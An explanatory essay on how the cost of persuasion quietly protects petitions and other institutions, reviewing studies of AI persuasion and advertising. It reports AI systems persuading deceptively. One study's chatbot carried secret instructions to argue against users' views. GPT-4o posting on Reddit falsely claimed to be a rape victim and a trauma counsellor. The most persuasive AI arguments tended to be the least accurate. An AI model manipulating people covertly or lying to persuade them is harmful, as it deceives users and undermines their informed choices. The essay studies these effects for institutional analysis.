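# Social safeguards that depend on persuasion being scarce and costly

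## How the cost of persuasion can protect an institution

Many institutions judge support for a cause by counting the people who have taken a deliberate step on its behalf. Election officials count signatures, fundraisers count donors, and a court waits until enough jurors agree. These counts are informative partly because it takes time and money to talk a stranger into taking that step. The expense keeps some weakly supported causes from reaching the number they need, even though no statute mentions it. But an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot can now hold a persuasive conversation for a few cents.

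A recent example comes from Oregon, where citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot if enough voters sign a petition for it. Initiative Petition 28 would have outlawed hunting, fishing and the slaughter of livestock. *Proposal to ban hunting, fishing in Oregon doesn't make November ballot* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that even its most ardent supporters acknowledged that Oregonians would not approve it. The chief petitioner, David Michelson, hoped instead to build a base of supporters and shift public opinion over time. The campaign handed in more than 142,000 signatures, but officials found only 104,262 valid, short of the 117,173 needed to put the measure on the ballot.

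Some signatures on any petition are invalid because the signer is not registered to vote in the state or has signed twice. Officials found that about 73 percent of the campaign's signatures were valid. At that rate, it needed nearly 160,000 signatures, some 17,500 more than it had. The rules did not bar unpopular proposals. A larger budget, or a pitch that persuaded more passers-by, would probably have closed the gap, and Oregon would then have voted on a measure that its own backers expected to lose. The campaign had gathered 2,000 signatures on its first attempt and about 40,000 on its second, and it presented the rise as growth in support in OPB's *Push to ban Oregon hunting, fishing fails first of two initiative signature tests* (2026). That may be right, but more volunteers or a better script could have produced the same rise even if Oregonians' views before anyone approached them had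 not changed.

The cost of finding those last signatures was an implicit safeguard, a protection that no rule states and that exists only because some action is costly or difficult. Legal theory has a close precedent in *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007), which used the term "latent structural constraints" for costs that the current state of technology happens to impose on some kinds of conduct. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private, and society needs no law against inspecting bags from a distance as long as nobody can do it. Policymakers easily overlook such protections, which can disappear suddenly when a new technology removes the cost. Surden advised looking for them early and deciding openly whether each one deserves an explicit rule.

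The parallel with petitions is imperfect because Surden wrote about practical difficulties that prevent unwelcome conduct, whereas asking a stranger to sign a petition is lawful and often admirable. The effort of asking matters because it makes the final count informative. A legislature can ban a scanner but could hardly ban persuasion, so if asking became easy, it would have to find another way to keep the count informative.

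Persuasion here means changing what a real person believes or does by communicating with them, honestly or not. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two economists, uses a similar definition. It excludes payment and coercion, and includes messages whether or not they carry information.

False participation, which includes forged signatures, fake comments and invented people, is a separate problem because nobody has changed their mind. In 2026, Florida's attorney general said that a campaign to legalise recreational marijuana had submitted numerous fraudulent petitions, which the campaign disputed (WUSF, 2026). Officials can detect forgery by checking the names. That check doesn't help when a skilful conversation persuades a voter who had no opinion to sign, because the signature is genuine.

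Costly persuasion can screen causes, separating well-supported ones from poorly supported ones, because the cost is harder for poorly supported causes to bear.

### The cheap-persuasion scenario

In the cheap-persuasion scenario, near-best persuasion comes to cost almost nothing per person, while AI gains no other ability. Anyone with a cause could then give every willing listener a conversation about as effective as the best persuaders can manage. The drop in cost is plausible, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers.

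The second half, which holds everything else fixed, is plainly artificial. AI in 2026 is broadly capable, and a campaign can use the same system to argue with voters, draft its bill and plan its spending. But the assumption isolates the effect of cheap persuasion. If an institution fails in the scenario, cheap persuasion is enough to break it. If it survives, it may still fail in the real world for other reasons, such as a flood of fake comments. In the scenario, humans must also still sign, pay, judge and act. Someone an AI convinces to give $500 must have $500, and a recruit it convinces must turn up.

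In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined chatbots that argue for a chosen conclusion and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Kokotajlo argued that such tools could grow much stronger before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can), because persuasion does not require general intelligence and weak versions of the tools already existed. The essay is labelled "speculation" and forecasts gradual progress and improving defences. But Kokotajlo thought even small gains would matter, such as a coach that makes requests 30 percent more likely to succeed. Kokotajlo also expected access to be uneven, so that the ideologies with the most money and data would gain the most.

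Barnes (2021) wrote in *Risks from AI persuasion* that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but no campaign has enough people to befriend every voter. An AI companion or assistant could spend that time with each voter. Barnes also suggested that AI systems may become persuasive early, because they can learn persuasion from short conversations with quick feedback, while planning over months is harder to train.

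Barnes also had doubts. Evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and only about 5 percent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017 despite all the money campaigns spend. She put the chance of "highly competent" persuasion at 15 percent. This meant persuasion that arrives at least a year before long-horizon planning and leaves about half of listeners trusting the AI above other sources, even after a warning that it may lie. She put the chance of a persuasive companion or assistant at 30 percent, and called these numbers "very made-up".

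The best-known version is a post on X from 25 October 2023 by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that strange outcomes might follow. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) judged that events had proved him right. By then Altman's own concern had shifted somewhat, and in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about deliberate takeover. Accidental persuasion falls outside the scenario, in which the people running a campaign always want something from their audience.

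Kokotajlo, Barnes and Altman all thought it plausible that AI would become highly persuasive before it became generally capable. The two abilities have developed closer together than in that scenario, so it is more useful for analyzing how institutions work than as a forecast.

### What a supporter costs

A simple model shows how the safeguard works. A campaign has to pay an attention cost, which is what it takes to get one person to read, listen or talk at all. It then pays a message cost, which is what it takes to produce the appeal or hold the conversation once the person is attending. Some share of the people contacted do what the campaign asks, and this share is the response rate. The total bill is then:

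**total cost = number required × (attention cost + message cost) / response rate**

Two hypothetical causes, one popular and one fringe, each spend $4 on every contact. The popular cause has a response rate of 40 percent, so each supporter costs it $10. The fringe cause has a response rate of 4 percent, so each supporter costs it $100. To collect 100,000 signatures, the popular cause would need $1 million and the fringe cause $10 million. Many organisations could raise $1 million, but very few could raise $10 million.

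Suppose better persuasion halves the cost of a contact to $2 and raises the response rate to 60 percent for the popular cause and 40 percent for the fringe cause. The popular cause then pays about $3.33 per supporter, and its cost for 100,000 signatures falls to about $333,000. The fringe cause pays $5 per supporter, and its cost falls to $500,000.

Two things have happened at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

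| Change | Popular cause, per supporter | Fringe cause, per supporter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.00 | $100.00 | 10 to 1 |
| Contacts cost half as much | $5.00 | $50.00 | 10 to 1 |
| Response rates rise | $6.67 | $10.00 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Both | $3.33 | $5.00 | 1.5 to 1 |

Cheaper contacts reduce every campaign's bill in the same proportion. The fringe cause still pays ten times as much per signature as the popular one, but a backer with $5 million can now afford a petition that used to cost $10 million. Higher response rates, by contrast, bring the two prices closer together. Before the change, an observer who learned that a campaign had paid $10 a signature could infer that plenty of people already liked the idea. When the prices are $3.33 and $5, what a campaign paid is little evidence of prior support.

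The model is crude. It holds the response rate constant, but a real campaign finds its most willing supporters first and spends more to win each later one. It also leaves out counter-persuasion, in which an opposing side tries to persuade the same audience.

Real figures suggest that the cost of attention may be the hardest to reduce. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. The advertisements cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68, and nearly 99 percent of that was spent finding someone willing to talk. To halve the cost of a contact, as in the invented example, persuaders have to get better at winning attention as well as using it, perhaps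 through a more inviting advertisement or opening line.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) gives a more formal account of how costly persuasion protects the public. An elite, such as a government, wants a policy that is worth H to it but can enact it only if at least half the public supports it. Moving support by a share x costs c(x), which rises ever more steeply as x grows. If the elite has no future to plan for, it tries to persuade the public only when raising support to one half costs no more than H, so a policy whose support starts too far below one half is not enacted.

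Suppose that c(x) = kx² and H equals 1, so that a lower k means cheaper persuasion. When k is 100, the elite can afford to move opinion by at most ten percentage points, so it cannot win a majority for a policy that starts with less than 40 percent support. When k falls to 25, that threshold drops to 30 percent. When k reaches 4, the elite can win a majority for a policy that nobody supported at the start. Kunievsky also finds that an elite unsure of what it will want in the future benefits from keeping the public close to evenly split, since swinging a divided public later costs little.

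### Measuring persuasion

The response rate mixes two groups. A signature gatherer outside a supermarket meets some voters who have wanted the law for years and only needed a clipboard, and getting them to sign is mobilisation: moving people who already agree to act. Other voters sign because of what the gatherer says to them. Economists try to measure this second effect with the persuasion rate, the share of people reached, and not already convinced, whom a message changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as:

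**f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)**

Researchers send the message to a treatment group, T, but not to a control group of similar people, C. In each group, y is the share of people who take the action and e is the share whom the message reaches. The last term, y0, is the share who would have acted without any message, which researchers usually estimate from the control group.

Correcting for how many people a message reached, and how many would have acted without it, can greatly raise the estimate of its persuasive effect. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If the mailing reached only 10 percent of the treatment group, and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent.

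In an experiment from the 1920s, the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent a reminder card to 3,000 voters and nothing to 2,700 others. Of those sent the card, 42 percent registered, compared with 33 percent of the others. This effect can be reported as a gain of nine percentage points (42 minus 33), a proportional rise of 27 percent or a persuasion rate of 13.4 percent, so readers need to know which measure a study uses.

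Another example shows why effective persuasion has been expensive. In New Haven in 1998, door-to-door canvassers raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, although they reached only 27 percent of the households on their list. Canvassing had a persuasion rate of 15.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for postcards with the same content, but it needed a person at the door. Some of this effect was surely mobilisation, since the formula counts what people do, whether they changed their minds or only needed a prompt. The paper *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true persuasion rate, which is the probability that someone who would not have acted without a message acts on it.

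The persuasion rate also helps explain why the fringe cause jumps from 4 to 40 percent in the invented example, a rise that may look rigged. If everyone is listening, the new response rate equals y0 + f(1 − y0), with f written as a fraction. If the response to today's ordinary pitch stands in for y0, the popular cause goes from 40 to 60 percent by winning over a third of the people who used to refuse. The fringe cause goes from 4 to 40 percent by winning over 37.5 percent of its own refusers, only slightly more. Equally strong persuasion produces a larger increase for the fringe cause because it has more people left to convince.

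How much of the screening survives therefore depends largely on whether persuasion works about equally well for both causes. Suppose that people resist the fringe cause more stubbornly, and that the new technology wins over only 5 percent of those who used to refuse it. The fringe cause's response rate would rise to about 9 percent, and at $2 a contact it would pay about $23 a supporter, compared with $3.33 for the popular cause. Both causes would pay less per supporter than before, but most of the screening would remain.

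The setting in which researchers measure persuasion matters as much as the formula. A survey experiment is a randomised test on people paid to take part, so their attention is assured. A field experiment is a randomised test in ordinary life, where people can ignore the message. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect would remain if the same video ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent.

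Conclusions about cost can depend on that guess. Chen and colleagues used the 1 percent figure for the advertisement, made no reduction for the chatbot, and got $100 per persuaded voter for advertising and $48 to $74 for AI. With the median expert's figure of 14 percent, the same calculation gives about $7 for advertising.

### Good causes that cannot pay

The money and effort needed to persuade people screen out good ideas as well as bad ones. Oregonians proposed nearly 90 changes to state law or the state constitution for the November 2026 ballot, and about a dozen cleared an initial hurdle. By late June only one petition was on track to qualify. OPB's *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot* (2026) reports that organisers of the others blamed a lack of time, volunteers and funding. When Initiative Petition 28 failed in July, the state had no statewide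 measure left for November.

One of the unsuccessful campaigns was for a human-rights initiative that included some changes a majority of Oregonians support. By January it had turned in few signatures, despite having a long time to collect them and spending well over $1 million (Willamette Week, *Only two groups have submitted signatures for 2026 ballot initiatives*, 2026). In Arizona, 2,000 volunteers collected 439,000 signatures for a right to vote by mail, but their campaign gave up a day before the deadline because it expected challenges to eliminate too many signatures (Sievers, *Mail-in voting initiative fails to make the November ballot*, 2026).

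The Oregon results count against the view that the cost of persuasion is a fair test. The petition whose backers expected to lose at the polls got further than the one whose provisions had majority support. The number of signatures a campaign collects depends on its money, organisation and zeal as well as on public support. Surden observed that latent structural constraints generally share this defect, because they block harmless or desirable conduct along with unwanted conduct. Easier persuasion would therefore give a hearing to some causes that already deserved one, and any replacement for the safeguard would ideally keep that benefit.

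### Five institutions

How much an institution relies on persuasion taking effort depends on how many people a persuader needs, how hard it is to get their attention, and what other rules apply. A petition needs many strangers, each of whom can walk past. A jury is small and has to sit and listen, so getting the jurors' attention takes almost no effort, and the protection must come mostly from something else. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250*, any elector may sign an initiative petition, and the Secretary of State prescribes the form, numbering and paper quality of the signature sheets. Those rules help officials establish that a signature is real, but they don't cover how the signer came to agree.

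| Institution | Sign of support | People to persuade | Other rules that protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions | Valid signatures | Many registered voters, mostly strangers | Signature checks, deadlines, the later public vote |
| Fundraising | Money given, or number of donors | People with money to spare | Contribution limits, disclosure rules, fraud law |
| Juries | A verdict | A few jurors who must listen | Jury selection, rules of evidence, limits on outside contact, appeals |
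| Recruitment | New members | People willing to give time or take risks | Criminal law, age limits, the group's own vetting |
| Consensus-building | Agreement, or no sustained objection | Members with a right to object | Membership rules, quorums, formal votes |

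## How persuasive conversational AI is, and how hard it is to get people to listen

AI has made it much cheaper to hold a persuasive conversation but has so far done little to get people to listen. That helps explain why AI looks so persuasive in experiments that pay people to take part, yet has had so little visible effect on elections.

### Why a persuasive message is hard to find

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treated the choice of what to say as a search problem. A persuader has a list of facts, F, and wants a listener to believe a claim, E, with a probability of at least p. The persuader may mention some facts and leave out others. The problem is then:

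**Does F contain a selection of facts, R, such that π(E | R) ≥ p?**

Here π(E | R) is the probability the listener assigns to the claim after hearing the facts in R. A lawyer deciding which witnesses to call and a canvasser with two minutes on a doorstep both face versions of this problem.

A selection of facts is quick to check but can be slow to find, because the number of possible selections doubles with every extra fact. Ten facts allow 1,024 selections, and 30 facts allow more than a billion. Testing the facts one at a time does not solve the problem, since each fact can change what the others imply. Suppose a listener considers eight possibilities equally likely, and the claim is true in four of them. One fact rules out all but three possibilities, and the claim is true in only one of those, so belief falls from 50 to 33 percent. A second fact, heard alone, also lowers belief to 33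 percent but leaves a different set of three. If the only possibility consistent with both facts is one in which the claim is true, a listener who hears both becomes certain of it. A persuader who had tested each fact alone would have rejected both.

Wojtowicz concluded that selecting facts to persuade someone is an NP-complete problem. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, but most computer scientists believe that no method finds solutions quickly in every case. This would help explain why law, politics and advertising have employed so many skilled people, and why someone who could have looked up all the facts may still be swayed by another person's selection of them.

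Wojtowicz's printed proof contains a mistake, but its conclusion still holds. The proof is meant to show that persuasion is at least as hard as exact cover, an NP-complete puzzle that asks whether sets can be chosen so that every item belongs to exactly one of them. It only requires that no item belong to all of the chosen sets, when it should require that no item belong to two of them. As a result, the persuader can succeed in the cases it constructs by stating every fact. A similar argument works with set cover, another NP-complete puzzle, which asks whether a limited number of sets can cover every item. In that argument, each fact rules out some possibilities that hurt the claim and one that helps it, so the persuader needs to rule out all the harmful ones with as few facts as possible.

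The theorem has limited bearing on AI. It concerns the worst case, and many real cases are easy. For example, someone who wants an average to look high can report the high numbers and omit the rest. The theorem applies equally to people and machines, so it gives no reason to expect AI to persuade better than people do. It does suggest that anything that makes thinking easier should make persuasion easier too. The model also assumes that somebody is listening, that the persuader can predict how the listener will react to each combination of facts, and that the listener never wonders what the persuader left out.

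### What AI achieves with a paid audience

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., Science, 2025), more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Their views moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more effective than a single written message (Simon, 2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). Prompting a model to pack in facts made it considerably more persuasive, while tailoring the argument to a person's attitudes and demographics helped little. The most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate (LSE, 2025, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*).

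In the other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for a leading candidate during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after about six minutes of conversation, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders.

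In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared how much AI and human persuaders changed people's political views. Each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. A computer then matched them with an AI or a human persuader for a text conversation, without telling them which. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated the position again. To isolate the effect of persuasion, the researchers compared these new ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

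The persuaders included 132 ordinary laypeople, who were online survey workers, and 87 selected laypeople, who had done best in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

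| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. (The figure of 4.1 compares them only with the AI in the same study. On that basis, AI's lead before coaching was 6.0.)

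Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, give or take 1.7.

Short, slow messages leave room for fewer claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the partner had made things up. This is good evidence that volume matters, but it does not prove that the claims themselves persuade people, because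 the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together.

Volume may also explain why an earlier comparison came out differently. Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people and found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a video of a human advocate or a campaign advertisement. Their chatbots wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second, less than the AI in the newer experiments wrote in an average reply. Chen and colleagues also used older models and compared them with a video rather than a debater, so length is only one possible reason.

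The most important result for screening is about people who initially opposed a position. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 percent of them supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various human persuaders. The fringe cause in the earlier example had to win over 37.5 percent of the people who used to refuse it, which now looks possible with an attentive audience, at least for some causes. But the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue well, and people might resist a proposal to ban hunting much more stubbornly.

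Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the positions again. In that group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An institution that records agreement within minutes, as a petition does, is therefore exposed to almost the whole effect. An election held months later is exposed to about a seventh of it, unless campaigns keep talking to the same voters. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

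### When nobody has to talk about politics

All these participants had agreed to discuss whatever subject the researchers gave them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, took that guarantee away. They built a general-purpose chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks for whatever they liked, along with a few set tasks. Then they split the users at random into three groups for another eight weeks:

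- The control group kept the normal chatbot.
- The stealth group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- The single-conversation group kept the normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely views differ), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a UBI of $1,500 a month, the stealth effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation's effect to about 21.

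Many people in the stealth group never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it fits easily into conversations about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 percent of the stealth group finished without having a conversation that mentioned UBI. Immigration and abortion would have given even fewer opportunities to persuade, since they came up in 0.3 percent and 0.04 percent of conversations.

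But missing the argument explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives about 0.068 standard deviations for those who heard it, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The gap therefore combines a factor of about two from lack of exposure with a factor of about five from the weakness of what people did hear.

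That weakness was partly due to brevity, as the sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among users whose conversations gave an opening to bring up UBI within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was about 0.14, although these users were not a random group.

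The experiment suggests that getting people's attention takes more than getting them to open a chat window. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but little of that conversation was about the researchers' subject. A persuader has to bring people to the topic and keep them on it long enough to hear an argument. Pushing harder also has drawbacks. Members of the stealth group were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

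These results are a better guide to what a company could do by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions than to what a campaign could do openly. A signature gatherer names the subject immediately, so the open conversation about UBI is the closer comparison once a passer-by has stopped to talk.

### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined the cost of finding listeners with the effect of talking to them. Computing costs only a few cents per conversation, far less than a person's time. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their debaters £30 an hour, or about £7 for a 14-minute conversation before bonuses. After the unpaid trial described earlier, Chen's team bought Meta advertisements that offered $1 to anyone who would talk to the chatbot. They spent $96.35 on the advertisements and $168 on gift cards and got 102 conversations, at $2.64 each including computing.

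They converted this into a price per vote using their own survey experiment, in which support for an immigration policy was still about five percentage points higher roughly a month after a conversation. At that rate, 100 conversations produce five extra supporters, so each supporter costs 20 times as much as a conversation.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per vote |
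|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, members of the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Unskippable YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The comparison in the last column is fragile because the team discounted only the advertisement's effect for real-world conditions. If both kept 14 percent of their effect, the experts' median estimate, the chatbot would cost about $340 to $530 per vote and the advertisement about $7. The price of advertising is also uncertain. Campaign practitioners put it at $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, but the range in Google's data was $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, advertising would cost $5 to $16 per vote even if it kept only 1 percent of its effect.

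The $53 figure is also weak because it counts everyone who made at least one statement to the chatbot. Only 73 of those 102 people made two or more. If the other 29 learned nothing, the price rises to about $73.

These estimates therefore don't show that AI is a cheaper way to win votes. They are more reliable on where further savings could come from. Free computing would cut the cost of a $2.64 conversation by only about 2 percent, while doubling its lasting effect would halve the cost per vote.

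Willing listeners may also run out. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, fewer than 1 percent had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes.

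### Reddit and the 2026 midterms

The most striking success outside a paid experiment came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In 2025, researchers from Zurich secretly used anonymous accounts to post arguments there by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that the model ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors had rated its written arguments at about the 78th percentile. In its Reddit posts, the model also falsely claimed to be, among other things, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

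Linch considers the study unethical but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The study is less realistic about how hard it is to get people to listen. Members of the forum had asked strangers to argue with them, so getting their attention took almost no effort.

Campaign texts, by contrast, go to people who didn't ask for them. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI system from the company Convos to text more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. About 1 percent of them, a little over 10,000 people, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the margin doesn't show whether the texts changed any votes, because nobody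 knows how the recipients would have voted without them.

If every one of those 10,000 replies had led to a conversation as effective as the open one about UBI, the conversations would have won over about 2,100 voters, or 2 for every 1,000 people texted. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts, with no AI to answer replies, raised turnout by 2.5 voters per 1,000 in the 2018 midterms. Getting a supporter to the polls is different from changing a voter's mind, but a very persuasive chatbot with a 1 percent reply rate still has an effect about the same size as that of a plain reminder.

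More campaigns tried conversational AI before the November midterms. They included the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who told CBS News he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some campaigns used them both to persuade voters and to learn what they cared about.

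Texting may also reduce some of AI's advantage. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, said in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) that the era of the long political text message was over. His company's bots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. An AI that kept to that style would resemble the restricted version that only tied with coached debaters. Matching debaters at a few cents a conversation would still be remarkable, but the AI could persuade only the people who answered.

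### How to read the gap

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door. Tadepalli reports that one midterm campaign got replies from only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted with chatbots, and that state influence operations using ChatGPT have attracted little notice.

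Tadepalli's boldest argument rests on the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90 percent of that. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, they should have produced a late swing toward Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument can rule out a very large effect, but not a modest one. Polls miss for many reasons, including who answers them and who turns out to vote. If the polls would have underestimated Democrats by five points without any AI advertising, and the advertising then won Republicans one point, observers would have seen the same four-point miss that they did see. Advertising that changed minds before the last polls would not have affected the polling error, because those polls would already have counted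 the people it persuaded.

The test also concerns the wrong technology. The experiments found that AI is persuasive in long conversations, while most of the midterm money that Tadepalli discusses went on advertisements, where AI makes the video but doesn't converse with viewers. Texting came closer to the experiments, but the low reply rates imply an effect too small to see in an election result. A Republican defeat would therefore be weak evidence about how persuasive AI is in conversation. A campaign could measure the effect by texting a random half of its list and comparing how the two halves vote in precincts or answer a later survey.

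Linch is less categorical, and guesses that AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion. AI has beaten champion debaters, but Linch's definition of persuasion includes winning attention, building relationships and shaping what a whole community takes for granted, none of which the debaters or chatbots did in the experiments. Linch gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to a few contrived tests, but acknowledges that ethical limits may have kept researchers from seeing what the models can do.

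Simon accepts the experimental results, but he thinks persuading people who are listening is the easy part. He thinks it is harder to get their attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. His account fits the evidence on reply rates well, but it fits less well with the 48 percent of opponents who changed sides, unless their new opinions faded, as most of the effect did.

Much of the disagreement between Linch and Simon is about what counts as persuasion. AI is better than experts at persuading people who are already listening, but it is still mediocre at the whole process, from getting a stranger's attention to keeping a convert. The cheap-persuasion scenario uses the narrower sense, since every willing listener gets an excellent conversation but nobody is made willing to listen.

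Attention may become easier to get as people take more of their questions to chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and politics, public policy or social issues more broadly came up in nearly 6 percent. When a user raises such a subject, the chatbot doesn't have to win their attention. But these users are probably the people most interested in politics, who tend to be the hardest to persuade.

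## What research on targeted advertising shows

Campaigns could cheaply send each person a message chosen for them long before chatbots could argue with anyone. According to *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), digital advertisements grew from 2 or 3 percent of political advertising spending in the United States in 2016 to 18 percent, or $1.6 billion, in 2020. That growth is a partial test of what happens when persuasion becomes cheap. In large field experiments, the effects of targeted advertising have usually been too small to detect, although it should have changed a great many votes if persuasion had been scarce mainly because good messages were expensive to tailor and send.

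### From a Like to a sale

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used a database that paired millions of Facebook users' Likes with their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. To predict personality from Likes, they averaged the scores of the users behind each Like, then picked the ten Likes most typical of extraverts and the ten most typical of introverts. The extravert Likes included "Making People Laugh", and the introvert Likes included "Stargate".

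The advertiser then chooses a message for each group. For a British beauty retailer, Matz and colleagues designed some advertisements to appeal to extraverted women and others to introverted women. They bought space in the feeds of women with the chosen Likes and counted the resulting clicks and purchases.

Allcott and colleagues found that about 62 percent of the political advertisements seen by Facebook users in their study before the 2020 election were targeted using data from the advertiser. Some campaigns uploaded lists of names or targeted people who had visited their websites. Others asked Facebook to find "lookalikes", users its algorithm rated as similar to the people on a list.

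### Why better messages can raise the price of attention

After choosing a message, an advertiser has to buy space to show it to users. Platforms sell this space by auction, usually just before a page loads. In a simple version, the highest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Allcott and colleagues put the average price of the presidential advertisements in their data at $25.10 per thousand views, or about 2.5 cents a view.

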